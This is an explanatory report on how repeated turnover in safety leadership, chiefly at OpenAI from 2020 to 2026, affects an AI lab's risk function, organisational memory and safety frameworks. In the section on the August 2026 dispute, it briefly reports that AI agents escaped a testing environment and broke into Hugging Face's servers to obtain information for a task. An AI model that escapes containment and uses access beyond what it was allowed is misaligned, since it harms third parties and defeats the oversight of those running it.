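# What repeated turnover in safety leadership does to an AI lab's risk function

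## What a lab's risk function is and what counts as turnover

Frontier AI labs, the best known of which are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They employ people who assess how dangerous a new model could be and who can argue for holding it back. Those people, the rules they apply and the committees they advise make up the lab's risk function. Safety leaders each head part of this work. OpenAI in particular has changed its safety leaders often since 2024, and has closed or merged several of their teams. To judge whether that matters, we need to know what safety leaders do and what exactly changed when one is reported to have left.

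### From a trained model to a released one

The work starts well before the public sees a model. Labs use their newest models internally for weeks or months before release, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues describe in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, six weeks before the company announced it. Internal use carries its own risks because a model inside a lab can often access training systems and private code that customers' copies cannot.

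The standard for judging a lab's risk function is the lab's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the lab must do about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies published one after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The frameworks began as voluntary policies but now have some legal force. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

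OpenAI has two such documents. OpenAI (2026) describes the older one, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of its approach. The newer one, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and explains how the company meets its legal duties. It covers four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation of people; and loss of control over the model. It addresses severe harms, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage.

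Staff first run evaluations, structured tests of what the model can do, and compare the results with ranked risk tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the middle tier if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known agent than the tools available in 2021. It reaches the top tier if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use connected equipment to carry out the whole production cycle without a human.

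Test scores alone do not determine a model's tier. A low score can help rule out a capability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it, because the tests measure proxies. OpenAI's staff also treat the capability a test finds as a minimum, because better tools around the same model may draw out more later. So they add evidence from human experts who attack the model, and sometimes from outside testers, and then make what OpenAI calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Who makes that judgment matters, because two competent teams with the same framework and scores could place a model in different tiers.

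Safeguards come next, such as classifiers that catch dangerous requests, along with monitoring after launch. Staff estimate the residual risk, which is the danger that remains with the safeguards in place. If it is too high, OpenAI's rule is not to deploy the model until further safeguards reduce it. If it is acceptable, the company records why, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasoning. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, makes recommendations that inform this justification.

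At OpenAI, the staff make recommendations, but the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). At many labs, an outsider cannot tell who makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. The highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and it was unclear who held a veto. The grades cover only what companies wrote down, and a lab may do more than that.

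At launch, the lab publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The risk function keeps working after that, and sometimes has to return to an earlier step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after staff saw failures that the existing pre-release tests had missed. Staff then built new tests from those failures.

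### Where safety teams sit in the three lines model

The standard way to divide this work in corporate risk management is the three lines model. The first line makes and sells the product and manages the resulting risks. The second line consists of risk specialists who help, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board. In a bank, these would be the traders, the risk officers and the auditors. The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in which 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body behind the model, published a new statement of it in July 2026 that left the core structure unchanged, according to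 Mims (2026) in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*.

In an AI lab, the researchers who train a model and the staff who turn it into a product are clearly the first line. Safety teams are harder to place. A team does second-line work when it tests a model for knowledge of bioweapons and tells management that the launch should wait, but the same team does first-line work when it builds the filter that lets the launch go ahead. OpenAI's advertisement for a head of preparedness, who leads its work on severe risks, combined both kinds of work. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), the person hired would set risk thresholds and determine when a launch needed restrictions, and would also need to turn research findings into working controls.

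The model allows such mixtures, but Schuett advised labs against relying on them. He wrote that technical safety teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, so labs should arguably not give them second-line duties. Labs do it anyway because they need the expertise. A common complaint about second lines in other industries is that they don't know enough to challenge the people taking the risks, and in an AI lab the people who do are mostly researchers who work close to the training teams. Using these researchers reduces the second line's distance from the people it is meant to challenge, which is another common complaint.

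In its 2020 paper on the model, the IIA said that second-line roles are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting line, but that the board should hire and fire the head of internal audit. Management can therefore usually replace a safety leader, but it should not be able to replace the head of internal audit on its own.

Few labs seem to have had a chief auditor. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) found no sign that the leading developers had set up internal audit, appointed a chief risk officer or formed a risk committee of the board. Two years later, seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described an executive risk officer in any detail. If those documents reflect practice, a safety leader at a lab has responsibilities that a bank would divide among several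 officers. Copying banks would not necessarily make labs safe, since Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk.

### Six events that reports run together

*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, August 2026) described a "spate of departures" from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams and gave four examples of people who had left the company: the head of ethics, the head of safety systems, the chief futurist, and someone who had previously led safety teams. From these descriptions, only the head of safety systems clearly left a job leading safety work. To judge what such departures mean for the risk function, we need to distinguish several kinds of event.

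When someone resigns, they choose to leave. David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic* in October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In a dismissal, the company makes the decision. OpenAI confirmed that same month that it had parted with three safety and alignment researchers and said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Outsiders can find it hard to tell a resignation from a dismissal because a company can press someone to resign.

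Reassignment takes a person out of the post but keeps them in the company. In 2025 OpenAI's Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had been overseeing preparedness, moved to lead recruiting. His move was followed by a vacancy, a period when a post has no holder or only an interim one. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI was still advertising for a head of preparedness in late December, at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity.

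Dissolution means closing a team and either ending its work or passing it to others. It can happen without anyone leaving the company. OpenAI dissolved its mission alignment team in February 2026. It moved the members to other parts of the company and made their leader chief futurist, as Çıtak reported in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (2026).

The sixth event is a change of reporting line, which can happen while everyone keeps their role. In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president, as Stan reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). The head of safety systems left at the same time, so the press covered the change mainly as a departure. But the safety staff who stayed would now take their objections to an executive who was also responsible for research.

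### Persons, posts and mandates

Turnover of persons means someone new holds the post. Turnover of posts means the company creates, abolishes, merges or moves posts. Turnover of mandates means the company changes what the holder may or must do, such as which risks to test for, which documents to see, and whether the holder can delay a launch or only comment on it.

Suppose a lab has one safety post, a head of model testing, who may delay any launch by thirty days and take the dispute to the board. Over three years four people hold the job, each with the same powers. The lab has high turnover of people but none of posts or mandates. Now suppose one person holds the job for all three years, but management cuts the thirty-day delay to ten days in the first year, replaces it with a right to be consulted in the second, and hands biological testing to the product team in the third. A count of departures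 would show no turnover, even though the holder can no longer do much of what the job once allowed.

| Event | Person | Post | Mandate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resignation or dismissal | Changes | Stays | Stays, unless management rewrites it for the successor |
| Reassignment | Changes | Stays | Stays, unless some of the work moves with the person |
| Vacancy | None, or an interim holder | Stays on paper | Someone else may exercise it, or nobody |
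| Dissolution | May stay at the lab | Disappears | Ends or passes to other teams |
| New reporting line | Stays | Moves in the hierarchy | The wording may stay while the holder's influence changes |

Real cases do not always fit one row. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said the team remained, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety. Neither side disputed that each subject now had its own senior lead, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. This was a dissolution if the team closed, but closer to a change of mandates if OpenAI's account is right. Either way the count of departures is zero, and it is more useful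 to ask whether anyone below the head of safety still looks at all the risks together. The label also has some practical importance, because the *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the head of preparedness among those who may propose changes to it.

### What turnover might do

Turnover may harm a lab by removing knowledge that was never written down. A written justification for a launch can record the conclusion and the main reasons, but probably not every doubt staff weighed or the near miss that made them add a particular test. When Robinson left, OpenAI lost the person who had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, according to 凤凰网. How much his departure harms OpenAI depends on what he and his colleagues wrote down and who remains.

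Turnover could also weaken what the economist Albert Hirschman called voice, which is trying to change an organisation from within by objecting. An interim head, or one who has watched two predecessors move on, may have fewer allies and less standing to tell management that a launch should wait. Turnover may also reduce outsiders' trust in a framework full of phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", because trusting such a framework partly means trusting the people who will apply it.

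New leaders may also improve the risk function. A successor may know more about the dangers that matter now, or may have more influence with executives who had stopped listening to the previous leader. Safety rules in this field become outdated quickly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that by August 2026 OpenAI regarded its original Preparedness Framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. A new leader might drop an old test sooner than the person who designed it would, but might also not know which failure the test was meant to catch.

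## Who has held the safety posts at the main labs since 2020

At different times OpenAI has had teams for trust and safety, superalignment, AGI readiness, safety systems, preparedness and mission alignment. Each has lost its leader at least once since 2023, and three closed around the time their leaders left those roles. No other lab has as long a public record of such changes.

The press tends to date a leadership change by the day the news came out, which at OpenAI has sometimes been weeks after the person stopped doing the job. Secondary reports also differ on when some teams began and which team replaced which.

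### OpenAI up to 2023

The first large departure came at the end of 2020, when Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues, including Daniela Amodei, the vice-president of safety and policy. OpenAI said the group was planning a new project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. The group founded Anthropic in 2021. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* calls the founders "an earlier wave of departing OpenAI safety staff", which is a little narrow because Dario Amodei had run research as a whole. Jan Leike joined OpenAI from DeepMind in early 2021 and led its work on alignment, which means getting models to do what people intend.

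OpenAI's trust and safety team dealt with customers who misused the company's products. The team's head, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023 to spend more time with his family and stayed on as an adviser. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, temporarily managed the team.

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Three directors who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) then lost their seats (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. One of the three directors was Ilya Sutskever, who remained the company's chief scientist for another six months.

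### Superalignment and AGI Readiness

Sutskever and Leike jointly led the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI announced the team in 2023 and pledged it 20% of the company's computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. *Fortune* reported that the team never received what OpenAI had promised, according to Obsolete.

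The team's two leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned within days of each other in mid-May 2024. Sutskever said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial", while Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes both and reports that Sutskever had "seemed to disappear" after Altman's return. The team may therefore have had only one active leader for its last six months. On 17 May, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into broader research.

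John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over the research on risks from advanced AI, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI disbands team dedicated to mitigating existential risk of AI*. Less than three months later, in August 2024, he left for Anthropic, which Leike had already joined. In February 2025 he moved to Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. By July 2026 OpenAI's head of alignment was Mia Glaese. It is unclear when she took over the work or whether anyone led it in between.

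A list of departures can easily include people who later return. In its article on Schulman's exit, Fortune (2024) also reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had "left the company" for what he called a sabbatical until the end of the year. Brockman came back, and in 2026 he was running OpenAI's product teams.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the wider world were prepared for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced on 23 October 2024 that he would leave two days later, after more than six years at the company. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Brundage wanted to work with fewer constraints and said OpenAI had placed growing limits on what he could publish. OpenAI offered him funding and early access to models for his later work, but he had not decided whether to accept because doing so might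 compromise his independence.

The team closed as Brundage left. Its economists went to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, and the rest joined other teams. Brundage's remit had already been shrinking for some time. Earlier at OpenAI he had worked on safety testing methods and current governance questions, but by the end his remit covered only a possible superhuman AGI. Meyer suggests that losing the economists may have finally prompted him to leave, though Brundage did not say so.

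### Kokotajlo's count

The best-known figure for the 2024 departures comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI that April. In August he told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on AGI safety and that about 16 remained. By those numbers, about 14 people, or 47%, had left. Goldman named ten of them, including Sutskever, Leike and Schulman. Kokotajlo did not think they had acted together: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up."

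This is one former employee's estimate, and OpenAI published no count of its own. It also depends heavily on who is counted in the 30, because other OpenAI staff worked on the safety of existing products, and some members of the old Superalignment team had moved to similar projects elsewhere in the company. The figure has since been repeated without some of these limits. Two months later, Meyer wrote that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had departed, a larger group than the one Kokotajlo described.

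### Safety Systems and the two committees

OpenAI's Safety Systems team, which has worked on model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities, has continued after two of its leaders left the role. Lilian Weng led it until 2024 and left OpenAI that November, saying she wanted to try something new. She then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati and others.

Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, succeeded Weng. According to The Next Web, he spent two years in the post, but he would have had only 20 months if he had started when Weng left the company. Weng probably gave up the team earlier, in August 2024, when she became vice-president of research and safety.

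In July 2026 Heidecke told staff that he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, set out the new structure in a memo that Zeff obtained for *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (2026). Glaese became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese. Chen wrote that one reason for the reorganisation was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Zeff does not report any reason Heidecke gave for leaving.

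The Next Web describes Glaese's post as newly created, though Weng had held the same title in 2024. The article also says this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. Within six weeks, OpenAI was calling Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim", but it is unclear whether the appointment had become permanent.

When a safety leader leaves, a committee seat may become empty too. OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman, other directors and five staff members: Weng, Schulman, Aleksander Mądry (who led Preparedness), Matt Knight (head of security) and Jakub Pachocki (the new chief scientist). Of the five staff members, only Knight and Pachocki still had the same or similar jobs at OpenAI by April 2025, according to Obsolete. Altman had left the committee by September 2024, when OpenAI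 announced Zico Kolter as its chair.

The staff-level Safety Advisory Group differs in that OpenAI planned for its leadership to change. A spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that the group rotated its leaders on one-year terms to balance continuity with fresh views. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had led it for two months at that point. Agarwal left the company in July 2026, Axios reported. If OpenAI kept to one-year terms, someone else was already leading the group by then, but the framework OpenAI published in April 2025 did not name the group's members.

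### The Preparedness post

OpenAI announced the Preparedness team, led by MIT professor Mądry, in late October 2023. Obsolete dates the team to December 2023, when OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI moved Mądry to research on AI reasoning in July 2024, without a public announcement. Days later, a group of US senators wrote to Altman about safety at the company. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over as head, while Tejal Patwardhan ran the team from day to day.

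His own departure from the post became public in mid-April 2025, when he wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team three weeks earlier, or about 24 March. He described the change as a return to hands-on work after years in management. He later took the job leading recruiting that SiliconANGLE mentions.

OpenAI then went without a head of preparedness for most of a year. It is unclear whether the company wanted one at first, since its spokesperson told Obsolete that it had spread the preparedness work across several teams and put all the governance under the Safety Advisory Group. By December, however, OpenAI was advertising the post, and in February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

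Scandinaro was head until OpenAI reorganised the work at the end of July. O'Brien's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team* summarises a *Financial Times* report that he would now concentrate on AI systems that improve themselves.

| Period | Head of preparedness | How the period ended | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late October 2023 to mid-July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | OpenAI reassigned him to research on reasoning | About 9 months |
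| Mid-July 2024 to late March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | He moved to a healthcare team | About 8 months |
| Late March 2025 to February 2026 | Nobody | OpenAI hired Scandinaro | 10 to 11 months |
| February 2026 to end of July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | He moved to work on self-improving AI | 5 to 6 months |
| From end of July 2026 | No successor in the August reports; subject leads under Saachi Jain | | About 4 months by early December 2026 |

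The vacancy of 2025–26 lasted longer than the tenure of any of the three heads. The post was vacant for roughly a third of the approximately 33 months between October 2023 and July 2026. Starting the count in December 2023 would reduce Mądry's tenure to about seven months and leave the others unchanged.

All three heads stayed at OpenAI, at least at first, when they gave up the post, so a list of people who left the company would miss these changes. Gizmodo's July 2026 timeline of departures, which it warned might be missing some details, runs from Leike to Heidecke and does not mention Preparedness.

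### The dispute of August 2026

In mid-August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Brockman said the company needed stronger safeguards because of its technical advances and that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

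OpenAI rejected the main claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August. The spokesperson said the research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026) added this response to the top of the published article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, and conceded that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

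Both sides agree that OpenAI has divided the work by subject, but they disagree about whether a team still exists above the subject leads. The three subjects match the "Tracked Categories" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the capabilities the company watches most closely for severe harm.

In its statement, OpenAI says the leads report to Jain and does not mention a head of preparedness. OpenAI's *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, a job advertisement online in June 2026, lists the Preparedness team under Safety Systems. So the head of preparedness probably reported to the head of safety systems before July. If so, OpenAI's main change was to remove the management layer between the subject leads and the head of safety. People could still call themselves the Preparedness team after such a change, which would make "disbanded" too strong. But OpenAI's denial would then leave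 out that the team had lost its one dedicated leader.

The report was more sensitive because OpenAI had revealed in July that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, to get information for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate.

### Mission Alignment, ethics and other posts

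OpenAI set up its Mission Alignment team in autumn 2024 under Joshua Achiam. According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, the team had seven people and worked to keep AGI development true to OpenAI's founding aim of benefiting humanity. OpenAI closed the team in February 2026, after about 16 months, and Achiam, the new chief futurist, said that its research was "wrapping up". Ropek (2026) reported the closure on 11 February in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. Çıtak gives that date for the closure itself, but it is the day the news broke, and the team may have closed earlier.

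Mission Alignment was at best a loose successor to Superalignment, though The Next Web calls it the successor and Gizmodo wrote that it seemed to be. Superalignment was a technical project on controlling very capable systems, while Mission Alignment was about the purpose of the whole company, and it started several months after Superalignment ended. Both teams, like AGI Readiness, closed without a second leader. Achiam left OpenAI in July 2026, after nine years there and about five months as chief futurist.

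Chloé Bakalar became OpenAI's head of ethics in August 2025 and left after less than a year, Axios reported in August 2026. Axios gives no reason specific to her departure and names no successor. It attributes the wider run of executive departures that summer mostly to strategy before a stock market listing. Those leaving included the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. One of Axios's sources called the departures an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders.

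Two other departures from OpenAI involved safety work on particular products and users. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, left about a year after Brundage, according to Gizmodo. In early January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, over an allegation of sexual discrimination that Beiermeister denies. Beiermeister had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation, according to Tech Brew's summary of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. The order of events does not establish why OpenAI fired Beiermeister.

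### Three dismissals and a resignation in autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later, they published a letter denying that they had mishandled anything. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) lists the letter's recipients as the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

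The two sides disagree about the cause of the dismissals. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI said its accusation rested on "a thorough investigation". OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and it gave no details of the alleged violations.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR about the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts. Without the investigation's findings, an outsider cannot tell whether the three broke a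 clear rule or OpenAI and its staff understood the rule differently.

The press describes the three as researchers, so these dismissals probably did not leave a leadership post vacant. But they removed people who were in direct contact with an outside investigator and with other labs. According to the letter, former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they had before.

David Robinson's resignation became public at almost the same time, on 3 October. Reports differ on how senior he was. The News International called him a safety leader, while Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, called him a staffer who had led the safety team's transparency work. His work on the launch reports makes him a leader of part of the risk function, even without a senior title.

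Robinson wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI was rushing from launch to launch without enough care. He thought AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep a single human mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

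### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic's closest equivalent to a head of preparedness is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the company applies its safety framework. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held the post first. Another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, succeeded him in October 2024, and McCandlish stayed at the company. The handover, which Anthropic announced publicly, looks orderly compared with the turnover in OpenAI's Preparedness post. McCandlish was also chief technology officer and Kaplan was also chief science officer, so neither was a full-time safety leader.

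Mrinank Sharma, who had led research on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026, the most public departure from the company's safety staff. In a two-page letter, he warned that "the world is in peril", citing several connected crises of which AI was only one, and described constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". He planned to study poetry, according to Tech Brew. His letter is much less specific than Leike's and Brundage's, and it does not identify a decision at Anthropic that he had opposed.

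Anthropic has also gained from OpenAI's turnover. Leike and Schulman moved there in 2024, though Scandinaro later moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. When safety leaders move between rival labs, the field keeps their general expertise, but their former employer loses their knowledge of its systems and past decisions.

At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the visible turnover is among the founders. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left in the same week as Sharma, which meant that half the founding group had gone. Tech Brew reports that both posted friendly farewells, while Musk suggested that the decision had been his. It is much harder to find out who at xAI has been responsible for testing models or recommending a delay.

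### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google's best-known change in safety leadership came before all the changes at OpenAI. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 and accused her of moving confidential documents out of the company. It put Marian Croak, a vice-president, in charge of the work.

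The Mitchell case resembles OpenAI's 2026 dismissals. In each, the company cited the handling of confidential material, while its critics suspected that the researchers' views had played a part. But Gebru and Mitchell mainly studied bias and other harms from systems already in use, and it was not their job to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release.

Google merged its Brain research group with DeepMind in 2023, and Anca Dragan became head of AI safety and alignment at the combined lab in 2024. Little else is public about who has held Google DeepMind's safety posts, and there is no equivalent of the Preparedness table for the lab.

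Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in 2022 and broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, moving most of its members to generative AI. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023, after a reorganisation had reduced it from about 30 people to seven, but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules. These teams worked mainly on fairness and product design, so their closures resemble the loss of OpenAI's head of ethics more than the changes in its Preparedness team.

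### Why OpenAI's record is the fullest

OpenAI's long list of departures is good evidence of its own turnover, but it doesn't tell us much about whether that turnover is worse than its rivals', because changes at OpenAI are easier to see. People who leave OpenAI have published their reasons unusually often, and its staff have shown internal memos to reporters. The 2023 board crisis and the planned stock market listing brought more coverage. OpenAI also gives its safety teams distinctive names, which makes it easier to notice when one disappears. A lab that never announces who runs its model testing could replace that person every six months without outsiders noticing.

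The record is incomplete even for OpenAI. The company did not announce the July 2024 and March 2025 changes in who held the Preparedness post, and the second became public only because Quiñonero Candela updated his LinkedIn page. One former employee told Obsolete that it had been hard to tell, even from inside the company, what OpenAI had promised on safety and who was working on it.

Press summaries introduce errors. Calcalist lists the AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams as predecessors of Preparedness, but Preparedness existed in 2023 and OpenAI set up Mission Alignment in 2024. TweakTown calls Leike a founder of OpenAI, but he joined more than five years after the company began. Appointment dates are generally less certain than departure dates, because the press seldom reports the arrival of a new safety leader unless the post has been empty for a long time.

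## What a lab forgets when its safety leaders change

When Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over OpenAI's Preparedness team in July 2024, he inherited a written framework and a working team. His predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, still worked at the company and could answer questions. Dylan Scandinaro probably had a harder start in February 2026, because he came from a rival lab and the post had been vacant for most of a year. How much he had to work out for himself depended on OpenAI's institutional memory.

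An influential 1991 definition by the management researchers James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson describes organisational memory as stored information from an organisation's history that people can use in present decisions (Quotewise, *James P. Walsh*). An organisation can store a lot that nobody can use. *In Praise of Organizational Forgetting* (Easterby-Smith and Lyles, 2011) gives the example of the glassmaker Pilkington, which kept old records in boxes. Each box had a barcode showing who had deposited it, but the company kept no list of the contents. To find anything, staff had to know what the depositor had worked on, and the depositor might have left long before.

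### Where a lab keeps its memory

A lab's memory is partly in people's heads and partly in its routines. A safety leader remembers who argued against a launch, which doubts the group set aside and how close the decision was. If staff once found a dangerous behaviour late, they may have added a check to every later launch, and new staff will run that check even if they don't know what prompted it. Levitt and March (1988) wrote in *Organizational Learning* that routines pass on the lessons of history but not the history itself. The missing history matters when someone wants to change a routine. A new leader who doesn't know why a test takes two weeks can't easily tell whether one week would be enough.

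A lab keeps some of its history in documents, including its safety framework, system cards and internal justifications for launches, and some in its tools. A filter may block a type of request because a tester once found an attack that used it, and will keep blocking it after everyone who saw the attack has left.

Outside assessors may remember an incident after the lab employees who handled it have left. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes bringing in four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. But their staff see only part of what happens, and OpenAI can't search their memories as it can search its own files.

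To use this knowledge, staff have to know who has it. Researchers call that shared understanding of who knows what a transactive memory system. It takes time to develop because people learn what their colleagues are good at by working with them (Argote and Ren, 2012). An organisation chart shows who is responsible for biological testing, but not who is likely to notice that a biology score looks wrong. After a leader leaves, the remaining staff may have all the relevant knowledge between them and still not know whom to ask.

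Knowledge that a departing safety leader hands over can still be lost if the recipient leaves too. In a farewell message reproduced by the Obsolete Newsletter, Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until October 2024, wrote that he was working closely with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to the new Mission Alignment team. OpenAI has since closed that team and Achiam has left, so neither man is at the company to explain anything Brundage passed on only in conversation.

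### What staff can write down

OpenAI's framework compares the help a model gives a novice weapon-maker with a baseline of the tools available in 2021. Staff can easily record the date and why they chose it, but they will find it harder to record how sure they were or what evidence would have led them to choose a different baseline. Without that record, a successor may treat a rough guess as a finding, or change a baseline that someone chose carefully.

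A lab can also easily forget which test once misled people. When OpenAI paused internal access to its model for long tasks in 2026, staff built new tests from the failures they had seen. Those tests preserve the failures, but not necessarily which older test had looked reassuring or why people had believed it. The next leader will want to know that when another reassuring result comes in. People may also prefer to leave it out of the files. Easterby-Smith and Lyles observe that organisations tend to bury major errors when planned moves take senior managers away from the work that went wrong.

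A lab can also forget promises, such as the commitments on monitoring that Mikita Balesni was working on with other companies before OpenAI dismissed him. The draft of such a commitment can be kept in a file, but if two people at different labs had an informal understanding about who would sign first, it would probably exist only in their heads and perhaps in a few messages.

Organisations leave some things unrecorded because recording them would take too much time or money. Levitt and March add that organisations sometimes declare that an exception is not a precedent. Suppose a lab launches a model with an incomplete test because the model differs only slightly from the last one. If the files record the launch but not the terms of the exception, a later leader may conclude that incomplete tests are normal.

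OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. Its guidelines cover how to investigate incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. If staff follow them, a new safety leader will have a much better record of such incidents. But OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to formalize these practices.

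### The chance that someone who was there is still in post

A simple calculation illustrates how quickly a lab can run out of safety leaders who were present at a decision, though it is not an estimate for any particular lab. Suppose a leader is equally likely to leave in any month, however long they have held the post. If the mean tenure is T months, the chance that a leader who took part in a decision is still in post t months later is e^(−t/T), where e is about 2.718.

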